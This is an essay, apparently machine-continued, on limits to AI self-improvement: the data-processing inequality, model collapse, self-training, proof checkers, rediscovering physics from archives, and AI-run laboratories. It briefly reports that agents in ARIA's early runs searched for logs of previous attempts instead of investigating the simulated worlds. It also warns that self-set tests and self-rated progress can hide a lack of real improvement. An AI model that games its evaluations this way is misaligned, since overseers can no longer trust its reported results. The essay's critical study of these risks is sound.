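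Suppose one of two equally likely flu strains is spreading in the hospital, so identifying it takes one bit of information. The ward model has trained on the first few patients, and its parameters favour the right strain with a probability of 0.9. About 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the parameters contain about 0.53 bits of information about the strain. The model then writes notes about a thousand imaginary patients. Someone who read them all could work out which strain the model favours, but would still be wrong about the real strain one time in ten. If the notes named the favoured strain only nine times out of ten, a single note would contain about 0.32 bits of information about the real strain.

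*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the inequality to a model that trains on its own output in rounds.

1. At the start of round t, the model's parameters M_t contain some information about X, which could be the strain of flu or anything else the model is meant to learn.
2. The model generates training data D_t. It has only M_t and random numbers to work from, so I(D_t; X) ≤ I(M_t; X).
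3. Training turns M_t and D_t into new parameters M_{t+1}. The data added nothing about X that M_t lacked, so I(M_{t+1}; X) ≤ I(M_t; X).

This holds for every way of generating the data and every training method, as long as no outside signal about X enters the loop. Random numbers might push the successor towards the right strain, but they do not help, because nothing in the loop can distinguish a lucky change from an unlucky one. A laboratory test on one real patient would be an outside signal, and the third step would no longer follow. A verdict of "right" or "wrong" on a guess is also an outside signal, but it supplies at most one bit, so a model may need many such verdicts.

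### Copying and correcting

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, ask what happens to the whole range of a model's output when its successor trains on it. Let Q be the probabilities with which the first model produces each possible text, and R those of the successor. With unlimited samples, the successor's average loss in training is

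H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) is the uncertainty in the first model's output, and the successor cannot change it. D(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far R departs from Q. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

A successor trained on a model's output achieves the lowest loss by copying that output, including its errors. Suppose 30 percent of the patients on a ward have a fever, but the model's notes record one for 50 percent. A successor that predicts 50 percent has an average loss of 1 bit per patient on those notes. One that predicted the true 30 percent would have a loss of 1.13 bits, and further training on the notes would push it back towards 50 percent.

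Outside data can correct the model. Zenil and colleagues mix them in with a weight α_s at step s:

Q_{s+1} = α_s P + (1 − α_s) Q_s,

where P is the distribution of the outside data. Each step multiplies the difference between the model and P by 1 − α_s, so after t steps the fraction of the initial error that remains is the product

(1 − α_0)(1 − α_1) … (1 − α_{t−1}).

The table shows this fraction for three schedules.

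| Weight of outside data at step s | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 0 |
| 1/(s+2) | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| 1/(s+2)² | 75% | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |

On the ward, the error starts at 20 percentage points. After ten steps, the model's notes would record a fever for about 37 percent of patients under the first schedule, 32 percent under the second and 41 percent under the third. Under the third schedule, the figure would never fall below 40 percent.

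The constant weight leaves 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, after ten steps. In the second schedule the weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the product is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × t/(t+1) = 1/(t+1),

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The error goes to zero although the weight does too. In the third schedule the weights are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The product begins 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16, and after t steps it equals (t+2)/(2(t+1)), which approaches one half.

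The original error disappears over time only if the weights add up to infinity (provided that none of them is exactly 1, which would remove the error at once). The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … approaches about 0.64. The share of outside data could therefore shrink toward zero, leaving the system to train almost entirely on its own output, and the system would still lose its original error as long as the share did not shrink too fast.

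The formula describes an idealised learner that matches each mixture exactly, and it treats the outside data as the truth. If nurses record fevers that patients do not have, the model will converge on the nurses' records.

### Model collapse

In practice, a successor trains on a limited sample of its predecessor's output, which can miss rare cases. Suppose that 1 percent of the ward's patients have a rare disease, and each generation of the model trains on 100 notes written by the previous one. The chance that none of the first 100 notes mentions the disease is 37 percent. If none does, a successor that learns only from those notes will never mention it, and neither will any later generation.

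We can measure the loss by the probability that two randomly chosen patients in the notes have different diagnoses. Zenil and colleagues show that if each generation simply reproduces the frequencies in a sample of N notes, this probability is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each time. With 100 notes per generation, it falls to 37 percent of its original value after 100 generations. Eventually every patient has the same diagnosis, determined by chance.

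This is a simple case of model collapse, in which models degenerate when they train on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse in *Nature* in 2024. Zenil and colleagues' calculation applies to pure resampling, not to neural networks in general, which can also distort what they copy.

Whether collapse happens depends largely on what developers do with the original data. If they replace the training data with each generation's output, a rare disease that drops out of the data once is gone. If they add the new notes to the original ones, every generation trains on the original cases again. According to Zenil and colleagues, replacing the data has produced collapse in experiments, while keeping or accumulating data can prevent it.

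Keeping the original data preserves only what they contain. If the original 100 notes had not included the rare disease, retraining on them would never add it. For the error to disappear, fresh outside examples have to keep coming. In the simple model used by Zenil and colleagues, the error disappears if the weights add up to infinity, as before, and the expected number of outside examples per generation grows without limit. Both conditions can hold even as the share of outside examples shrinks towards zero. For example, if generation s trains on (s+2)² examples and a fraction 1/(s+2) of them come from outside, it gets about s+2 outside examples, one more than the generation before.

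Language models that train on their own solutions to mathematics problems also lose variety. Wang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model this way for 15 rounds and tested it on 500 problems it had not trained on.

| Round | Correct on one try | Solved at least once in eight tries | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
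| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

The data-processing inequality does not explain this decline, because it sets an upper limit but does not prevent a model from staying at that limit. This run was also not a closed loop, since the researchers marked the model's answers against reference answers. They attribute the decline to repeated training on solutions that the model could already produce, which makes it concentrate on fewer and fewer of them, evidently even when the marking is correct. Over 15 rounds, six existing methods of self-training all showed the same rise, plateau and fall.

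Their remedy is to stop the loop once it produces nothing new. After each round, they fit a small second model to that round's questions and answers, then measure how much worse it predicts the next round's. They stop when the difference is close to zero for two rounds running. This raised the six methods' average accuracy from 39.0 to 46.3 percent.

### Information and skill

The main objection to using the data-processing inequality against self-improvement is that the inequality limits what a model can know about the world, but not what it can do. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287. Because the factors follow from the number itself, finding them gave Cole no new information about the world, but it let him answer a question he could not answer before.

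Zenil and colleagues make the point with a search. Imagine eight patient files, exactly one of which records a fever. The files contain the full three bits needed to identify that patient. A reader with time for only b of the n files gets, on average,

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b)

bits. With eight files and time for four, this is 3 − (4/8) × 2 = 2 bits. More reading gives access to more of the information, although the files stay the same. Computation can work in the same way on a model's training data, by making usable what the data already contain.

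The objection is stronger for mathematics. Mutual information measures uncertainty about something that could have turned out differently, such as which strain of flu is spreading. Whether a given number is prime could not have, so in information theory there is no uncertainty to reduce. Both sides of the inequality are then zero, and it places no limit on progress. Wang and colleagues let X stand for "the target capability", which covers both cases. Their argument is sound if the capability is knowing facts such as which strain is spreading, but it sets no useful limit if the capability is doing arithmetic.

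Their own results support this reading. In their main experiment, one copy of a model writes mathematics questions and another answers each question several times. The system treats the most common answer as correct, even if it is wrong, and trains the second copy to give that answer. The first copy gets the highest reward when about half of the answers agree, which keeps the questions hard but manageable. With the stopping rule and extra weight on new material, the average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 53.6, although no answers came from outside.

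Voting can improve a model because its answers vary. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60 percent of the time. If its tries are independent, the majority answer from nine tries will be right 73 percent of the time, so training on that answer improves the model. But if the model is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority will be right just 27 percent of the time, and training will entrench the mistake. This kind of closed loop can therefore make a model more reliable where it is already mostly right. Adding questions from outside, which the model still answered and marked itself, raised the average by another 2.1 points.

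### Games, programs and proofs

Self-training can go much further with a better check than the model's own majority answer. The classic case is self-play in board games. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself. It generated every move it trained on, but the rules of the game determined who won, and no change in the program's play could alter those rules. Zenil and colleagues therefore do not count self-play as a closed loop. The rules of chess also determine the best move in every position, so a player who knows them needs no further facts, only a way to work out what they imply.

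Zhao and colleagues extended the idea to programming in *Absolute Zero* (2025). Their model invents small tasks, such as predicting what a program will output for a given input, and a computer runs the program to check the answer. When Wang and colleagues trained two models this way, their average scores on the seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 46.5 and from 49.3 to 52.7. An earlier version of the voting method scored higher, at 48.9 and 54.7, although voting is a less reliable way to check answers. That method used mathematics questions for training, which may have helped more on mathematics tests than accurate marking of programs did.

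Mathematics has the strictest test of whether an answer is correct. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. In December 2026 Anthropic published a counterexample, found by an internal version of its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator moves each point of a space to another by a linear rule, and an invariant subspace is a flat part of the space that the operator maps into itself. When a globe spins, for instance, its axis stays where it is and the plane of its equator turns within itself. The counterexample is a bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a kind of space with lengths and angles, that has no closed invariant subspace besides the zero point and the whole space. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether such an operator existed.

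*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), an outside check, found that three separate proof checkers accepted the proof, which uses only three standard axioms. Removing the requirement that the subspace be closed makes the statement false, and Lean rejected the proof when the auditors did this.

The counterexample is one of many such results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, solved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November. These results required no measurements, so they are very strong evidence that a system can become far more capable in a field without new information about the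 physical world.

Wang and colleagues say that verification from outside the loop can add information about X, which is true for facts like the strain of flu. But a proof checker is a fixed program that contains no observations, and a model could in principle have a complete copy of it and follow its rules step by step. The checker is independent of the model's judgement, though it need not be outside the computer. It is valuable because it rejects invalid proofs however confident the model is, and because training the model does not change it.

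People still help connect a checked proof to the question it answers. A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the problem mathematicians had in mind, which is a small version of the symbol grounding problem. *Go Check Yourself* dealt with this by spelling out every definition in the invariant subspace proof, and confirmed that the proof concerns Hilbert spaces and not only the broader class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians had found counterexamples in the 1980s. This work takes time when there are many results. In October 2026 OpenAI released work on 372 open problems, and 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), nobody had confirmed four days later that the formal statements matched the original problems.

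People also chose the problems. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 of them to its model. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out that anyone can produce open problems, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but that hardly any of these would lead to further insight. A proof checker tests only whether a proof is correct, so it would accept a correct proof of that digit's value just as it would accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

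The quality of the signal used to judge improvement seems to matter well beyond mathematics. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked these signals from strongest, such as formal proof checkers, to weakest, the model's own opinion. They found that systems improved most where the signal was strongest. Without outside feedback, models mostly failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made it worse. When models revised their own translations of literature, the results became more fluent, but the gains in accuracy were smaller and less consistent. The survey compares studies of very different systems, so it can't show how much of the pattern is due to the signal and how much to the task. Subjects with strong signals, such as mathematics and programming, may also be easier to practise.

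### Where AI research falls

An intelligence explosion would require AI systems to get better at AI research in particular. Much of that research resembles mathematics more than medicine, because its experiments require computation but no new observations of the world. In a typical experiment, a researcher changes the training procedure, trains a small model and measures how well it predicts text that was not in its training data. The code, the data and the random numbers determine the result, apart from small effects of the hardware. Nobody can predict the result without doing the computation, just as nobody could find the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 without calculating them.

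AI systems could therefore discover better ways to train models from existing data. If the resulting models extracted more from the same data, they would know more about the world than their predecessors. According to Zenil and colleagues, more computation can bring a learner closer to everything the data contain about a subject, but never beyond it. That limit depends on what people have already measured and written down.

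Other parts of AI research depend on outside signals. Researchers score a model on text it was not trained on, and that text came from people who were writing about something. The speed of a new program depends on physical chips, so someone has to run it and time it. Researchers have to observe patients to learn whether the ward model's alarms help them, because a model's scores on a written medical exam could keep rising without showing this. AI research also needs chips and, for some questions, physical experiments.

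A more basic difficulty is that the standard of success has to change. Chess programs could use the same rules throughout, but AI researchers have to replace their tests as they become too easy for the models. Zenil and colleagues worry about a system that also takes over the job of replacing the tests. If the same family of models proposes the changes, sets the tests and marks the results, a rising score may only mean that the models agree with one another more or that the tests have become easier.

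AI systems already do a substantial part of AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic published the figure to show the public how far AI is building the next version of itself. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) explains that "leading" is one level below full autonomy on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. At that level, an AI system can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

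To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it was automated. Claude models supplied both the evidence and the judgement about their own share of the work, an arrangement much like the loops that Zenil and colleagues warn about. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measurements from inside the company. Generous rating could explain a rise from under 1 to 26 percent in six months only if the raters' standards changed a great deal in that time, but the exact percentage is less reliable than the finding of a large rise.

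The estimate also measures only who does the work. If Claude runs an experiment and scores the result on unseen text, the text provides the same outside information as when a person runs the experiment. Claude could therefore lead all of Anthropic's research without the research relying any less on outside information.

Chen and colleagues identify choosing what to work on as the main task that still needs people. They divide it into two problems. The first is checking whether a proposed direction turned out well, which better judges could help with. The second is deciding what is worth checking, which is Tao's difficulty applied to AI research, and no judge of finished work can settle it.

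Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that self-improving systems lack something else that lasting improvement requires, the ability to simulate their own workings and predict the effect of changing them. They reason by analogy with John von Neumann's theoretical self-reproducing machine, which contains a description of itself. Von Neumann held that below a certain level of complexity, machines can build only machines simpler than themselves, while above it they can build equally complex or more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that a program that can simulate itself in this way can exist, but find no evidence that current language models have complete access to themselves in this sense.

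This may explain why models are poor at improving their own design, but even a system that could predict exactly how a change would affect its answers would still need a standard for judging which answers were better. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a given change is an improvement, and they note that existing self-improving systems depend on outside tests that people designed.

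### Without people or without the world?

Zenil and colleagues distinguish a system that works without people from one that is cut off from outside information, though the two are often conflated. A laboratory running without people could get unexpected results from its instruments every day. A team of engineers could also spend a year training a model to make its outputs consistent with one another, without giving it any outside information. The ward model could have human involvement, outside information, both or neither.

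| | People take part in training | No people take part |
|---|---|---|
| With an outside signal | Nurses check the model's alarms at the bedside | Software compares the model's forecasts with later thermometer readings |
| Without an outside signal | Developers retrain the model on its own notes and check that the new version matches the old | The model writes questions, votes on the answers and trains on the winners |

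The data-processing inequality applies to both cases in the bottom row, because the developers in those cases contribute work but no information about patients. It does not apply to the case at the top right. That system still depends on people to make the thermometers and keep them accurate, but it doesn't need anyone to tell it which forecasts were wrong.

A system that receives no new information from outside could become excellent at mathematics and at the parts of AI research that only need computation, but it could not find out which strain of flu arrived this winter. It would also have trouble noticing its mistakes about the world, because its answers could become more consistent as they became less accurate. Similarly, thermometers that drift by the same amount still give matching readings.

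## How much could an AI system learn from measurements people have already made?

An AI system that receives no new data can still study everything people have already recorded. The data-processing inequality means it can't extract more information about the world than those records contain, but people may have noticed only a small part of that information. If so, the system could learn a great deal about the world before it needed another measurement.

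### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known statement of the optimistic view is *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Stars across the galaxy begin to brighten and dim, one change per second, timed to reach Earth in order. After a month and a half, astronomers have 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 512 by 256 cells. The people are much cleverer than we are, and they have ten years to study each grid before the next arrives. From the first, some of them suspect they are seeing objects in a five-dimensional space. The second supports this theory over its main rival, the third shows how the objects accelerate, and they predict the fifth almost exactly.

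Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

Yudkowsky's standard of comparison is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that would need infinite computing power. It considers every hypothesis a computer program can express, gives simpler ones more initial probability, and updates on the data. Yudkowsky grants that even with this method, one bit of data can on average eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and it carries no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation. But repeated halving narrows the possibilities quickly. An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 7.4 million bits, while a program stating a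 law of physics might need only thousands, so the number of bits is not the main obstacle.

### What the frames leave open

In a video shot at 30 frames per second, an apple released at the first frame falls about 5 millimetres by the second frame and 22 by the third. An AI system that knows the scale and the frame rate can estimate the apple's acceleration from these distances.

Webcam images of a falling apple are not enough to find Newton's law, under which gravity is slightly stronger closer to the Earth's centre. After a metre of falling, the apple would be only about 0.05 micrometres lower than if its acceleration had stayed constant. That is less than a thousandth of the width of a hair, and a webcam pixel might cover a whole millimetre.

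The computational physicist who blogs as titotal (2023) makes this kind of objection in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Two falling apples attract each other too weakly for the motion to be visible, so their fall looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the attraction is under 3 trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. The post understates the resulting acceleration tenfold, but even at the correct value each apple moves only about a nanometre in ten seconds. To measure the attraction between masses in the laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out moving air.

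Many other theories fit the video too. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton's theory, the system would have to suppose that something out of view was about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple. The pictures in titotal's post were computer graphics, so the programs that made them did not include Newton's gravity or Einstein's.

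The spaceship is an awkward example for titotal, because Einstein also started from the idea that a person in a closed lift could not distinguish gravity from acceleration. A system that considered this ambiguity might well include something like general relativity in its list of hypotheses. Yudkowsky claimed only that the system would be considering the theory, whereas titotal argues against the stronger claim that the system would give it a fairly high probability. The stronger claim matters more in practice, because a system that can't tell which of its many hypotheses is right can't build anything that depends on the answer.

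### Noise and false laws

Measurement errors can make a law impossible to identify even when the data include the right quantities. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, generated data from known formulas and added random errors. They then looked for the formula that gave the shortest description of the data, counting both the formula and the errors it left unexplained. With 100 data points from one formula, the true formula gave the shortest description when the errors were small. Once the typical error passed about 0.6, another formula sometimes gave a shorter one. Above 2, this happened for virtually every dataset, so no method could identify the true formula from the data alone.

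More data raises this threshold. For large datasets, it is at most about

s = √[ V × N / (2Δ + (k − 1) log N) ],

where N is the number of data points, V is the variance of the true formula's values, and k is its number of adjustable parameters. Δ measures how much less likely the formula seemed in advance than a trivial one, such as "the answer is always 3". If V = 1, k = 1 and Δ = 10, the threshold is about 2.2 with 100 data points and 22 with 10,000. A large archive can therefore reveal a law that a small one hides, as long as the errors really are random. If two apples always disturb the air in a way that pushes them together, as titotal suggests they might, filming more apples will not separate the push from gravity.

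A system can also predict well without finding the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the positions of orbiting planets. Its predictions were accurate, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each part of the data. They concluded that it had learned a patchwork of rules of thumb. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why, focusing on inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that lead a model to prefer some explanations to others.

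Other programs have recovered laws from clean data. Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark generated data from 100 equations in Richard Feynman's physics lectures, and their system recovered all 100, according to Deccan Herald's *Can a computer devise a theory of everything*. Because the data came from the equations, it already contained the right variables. Physicists often have to work out which variables matter before they can look for a formula.

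### The 1911 test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of whether an AI system can make this sort of discovery. Developers would train a language model only on what people knew by 1911, then see whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the proposal and early attempts at it.

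Much of the relevant evidence existed by then.

| Measurement | Date | Why it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury's orbit turns faster than Newton's theory predicts | 1859, improved in 1882 | General relativity explains the difference |
| Light shows no sign of the Earth's motion through an "ether" | 1887 | Special relativity, Einstein's theory of 1905, explains why |
| Different materials fall alike, to about 1 part in 20 million | Around 1890 | It suggests that gravity and acceleration are equivalent |
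| The Sun bends passing starlight | 1919 | It distinguishes Einstein's theory from Newton's |

The closest point of Mercury's orbit to the Sun moves round by about 575 arcseconds a century. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532, which leaves 43. General relativity predicts an extra turn on each orbit of

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)],

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the orbit's average radius (half its longest diameter) and e a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, and 415 × 0.1035 ≈ 43. Astronomers knew every number in this calculation by 1911.

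They also had other explanations. Urbain Le Verrier, who discovered the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, attributed it to an unseen planet closer to the Sun. He had correctly inferred Neptune's existence the same way, from irregularities in Uranus's orbit. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Hendrik Lorentz explained the missing ether effect by suggesting that objects shorten as they move through the ether, which would cancel the expected signal.

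Einstein thus reached general relativity and checked it against Mercury's orbit without any measurement made after 1911. This is probably the best historical support for Yudkowsky's view that people underuse their data. But the data came from centuries of telescope observations and from experiments designed for the purpose, a much richer source than a webcam.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, draws a pessimistic conclusion from the same history. Einstein had too few observations to reach his theory by generalising from many cases, and he could not deduce the assumptions that his deductions started from. Zahavy argues that Einstein needed a third kind of reasoning, abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis that would explain a puzzling fact. He thinks language models could derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but are "structurally incapable" of proposing them. He suggests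 that models that can simulate physical situations from sensory data might do better.

In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to 张, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan told reporters that the system had introduced some small new abstractions, although it also combined ideas already in the literature. The result counts against the view that models can only repeat familiar patterns, but it doesn't settle Zahavy's point, because the system was given the conjecture and the axioms.

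### Models that stop at a date

Asking a current model to pretend that it is 1911 would not be a fair test. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge. Researchers have therefore trained models from scratch on old text.

- Michael Hla trained Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He gave it descriptions of phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and also Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. According to 张, it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Mostly it failed, and imitated the style of old physics without connecting the phenomena.
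- *GPT-1905* trained on about 40 billion tokens of English from before 1905. Its model card says it knows of Max Planck's early work and Lorentz's electron theory but not of special relativity.
- The model in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) has 7 billion parameters. It needs about 1.24 bits to encode each byte of text from before its cutoff and 1.60 for later text, so later text surprises it more.
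- Talkie, described by Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, has 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. Given a few examples of Python code, it wrote a function to decode a simple cipher by changing one plus sign in the encoding function to a minus. All its correct programs were about this simple.

None of these models comes close to rediscovering relativity or quantum mechanics, but the results provide little evidence about whether a stronger model could do so from the same record. The models are tiny by current standards, and their English training text leaves out the German in which Einstein and many of his colleagues wrote. The scans are also poor. Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30 percent as efficiently from text transcribed by conventional software as from text transcribed by people, or about 70 percent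 as efficiently after simple cleaning. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text.

A success would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge still reaches these models. Talkie contains information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War, presumably from misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. Its developers also used current Claude models to train it for conversation. A hint about gravity could reach a model in the same way, and Hla's prompts explicitly included one.

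ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, avoids the need for a cutoff by having AI agents discover the hidden rules of simulated worlds. These rules cannot be found in existing papers. In early runs, though, agents sometimes looked for logs of previous attempts instead of investigating the world.

### Two tones with the same recording

Some facts never get recorded, even when the instrument works perfectly. If a microphone's signal is stored as 1,000 readings a second, a 100 Hz tone and a 900 Hz tone of the same strength, both starting at a peak, will produce exactly the same readings.

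| Reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Hz tone | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |
| 900 Hz tone | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |

Between one reading and the next, the 100 Hz tone completes a tenth of a cycle and the 900 Hz tone nine tenths. Going nine tenths of the way round a circle leads to the same place as going a tenth of the way backwards, and a cosine has the same value either way. For reading number n,

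cos(2π × 0.9n) = cos(2πn − 2π × 0.1n) = cos(2π × 0.1n).

No analysis of these readings can separate the tones, which is the same difficulty as with Cariani's missing features. Engineers normally prevent the confusion by filtering out frequencies above half the sampling rate before they take readings. A second recording at a different rate can also resolve it. At 1,100 readings a second, the 900 Hz tone would look like a 200 Hz tone, while the 100 Hz tone would still look like 100 Hz. Combining two archives may therefore resolve an ambiguity that is present in each.

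The same ambiguity can make finding laws computationally hard. In *Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard*, Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf (2010) consider an experimenter who has complete snapshots of how a system has changed by certain times. Parts of the system may have gone through any number of extra cycles between snapshots, so the experimenter must search many candidate equations for one that is physically possible. They prove that this search is NP-hard, like finding a smallest grounding set in a dictionary. More snapshots or greater precision would not make the search easy in general.

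This result concerns the worst case. Cubitt and colleagues also give a method that works for systems with few components, and they note that theoretical considerations may narrow the search for fundamental laws. Their proof is therefore a weak objection to the idea that a superintelligence could find Einstein's equations, but a serious one to the hope that it could work out the dynamics of any complicated system from enough data.

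### Three causes with the same statistics

A record of what happened can also fail to show what caused what. Suppose a hospital's archive shows which patients slept badly (X), were in pain (Y) and had low mood (Z). Half the patients were in pain. Of these, 90 percent slept badly and 80 percent had low mood. Of the rest, 10 percent slept badly and 20 percent had low mood. Sleep and mood were unrelated among patients in pain, and also among those without pain.

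Three causal structures fit these figures equally well. Bad sleep might cause pain, which causes low mood (X→Y→Z). Low mood might cause pain, which causes bad sleep (X←Y←Z). Or pain might cause both (X←Y→Z). All three can produce exactly the same proportion of patients with each combination of symptoms, so a million more records of the same kind would not show which is correct.

An experiment would. Suppose doctors relieve everyone's pain with a drug that has no other effect.

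| Structure | Sleep badly afterwards | Low mood afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| X→Y→Z | 50% | 20% |
| X←Y←Z | 10% | 50% |
| X←Y→Z | 10% | 20% |

Relieving pain changes only the things that pain causes. If bad sleep was the cause of the pain, it stays as common as before.

Observation can sometimes distinguish causes without an experiment. If bad sleep and low mood each caused pain independently, sleep and mood would be unrelated across all patients, but in this archive they are related. Records of which symptom came first might also help. Archives also contain many past experiments. If an old trial had assigned the painkiller at random and recorded sleep and mood, a system could find the answer there even if nobody had asked the question at the time.

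### What is still in the archives

Astronomers have used AI to make discoveries in old data. In 2017 Christopher Shallue and Andrew Vanderburg trained a neural network on about 15,000 signals from NASA's Kepler space telescope that people had already classified. They applied it to 670 stars with known planets and found two more planets, one of them the eighth around the star Kepler-90. In January 2026 the European Space Agency reported a much larger search, in which David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez used a neural network to examine nearly 100 million small images from the Hubble Space Telescope's archive in two and a half days. They found more than 1,300 unusual objects, over 800 of which were new to the scientific literature.

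Both searches found objects that a telescope had recorded and people had overlooked. DeepMind's AlphaFold went further, learning from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over five decades and predicting more than 200 million others. In an interview published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Hassabis suggests that such success may be common, because most things in nature have a stable structure that a neural network might be able to learn.

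Historical documents may have similar potential. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, Breen (2026) describes using GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to trace alchemical knowledge and decode seventeenth-century letters. He expects historians working with such models to make many advances, and thinks the models do best when experts have already identified the problem, the sources are digitised, and the answer can be clearly proved or disproved.

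Those conditions suggest that an AI system could learn most from existing measurements where people collected far more than they could examine, and where one part of the record can check a conclusion drawn from another. Astronomy meets both conditions unusually well. General relativity shows that even a well-studied record can support a new theory, but nobody can say how many other theories existing records could support, because a theory that nobody has thought of doesn't show up as a gap in the data.

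Medical records are likely to be more uneven in what an AI system could learn from them. A hospital's old charts might show that a drug works less well at night, if nurses happened to give it at different hours for reasons unrelated to how ill the patients were. The charts probably wouldn't show which strain of flu a patient had in 1985 if nobody kept a sample.

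## How much of AI-run experimentation still depends on people?

An AI system needs new samples to find out which strain of flu is spreading this winter, however thoroughly it has studied old records. A person or machine has to swab a patient, carry the swab to an instrument, keep the instrument working and interpret the reading. Robots and language models now do much of this kind of work in self-driving laboratories, where software chooses each experiment based on earlier results and robots carry it out. The amount of work left to people varies greatly from step to step.

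### Who does what

The table shows roughly how the best-documented laboratories of 2025 and 2026 divide the work.

| Step | AI systems and robots | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Pick narrower questions within a subject | Choose the subject and the goal |
| Design | Propose mixtures, doses and follow-up tests | Set the limits, and write or approve many procedures |
| Supplies | Suggest materials | Buy, prepare and load them |
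| Handling samples | Move, pour, seal and heat standard containers | Refill, clean up and connect cables |
| Running the instrument | Start it, write control code and collect readings | Install it and connect it |
| Calibration | Measure known samples and compute the conversion | Supply samples whose values are known |
| Repair | Retry after familiar faults and stop after others | Clear jams and fix hardware, sometimes remotely |
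| Interpretation | Analyse data and propose explanations | Check important claims |

Choosing the research problem is the step that people have handed over least. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sorts systems into six levels of autonomy, from 0 to 5. At level 3, a system selects and runs experiments and updates its model, but people set the question and the available actions. At level 4, it also formulates narrower questions within a broad field that people define. According to the article, present systems rarely decide for themselves which scientific problems are important.

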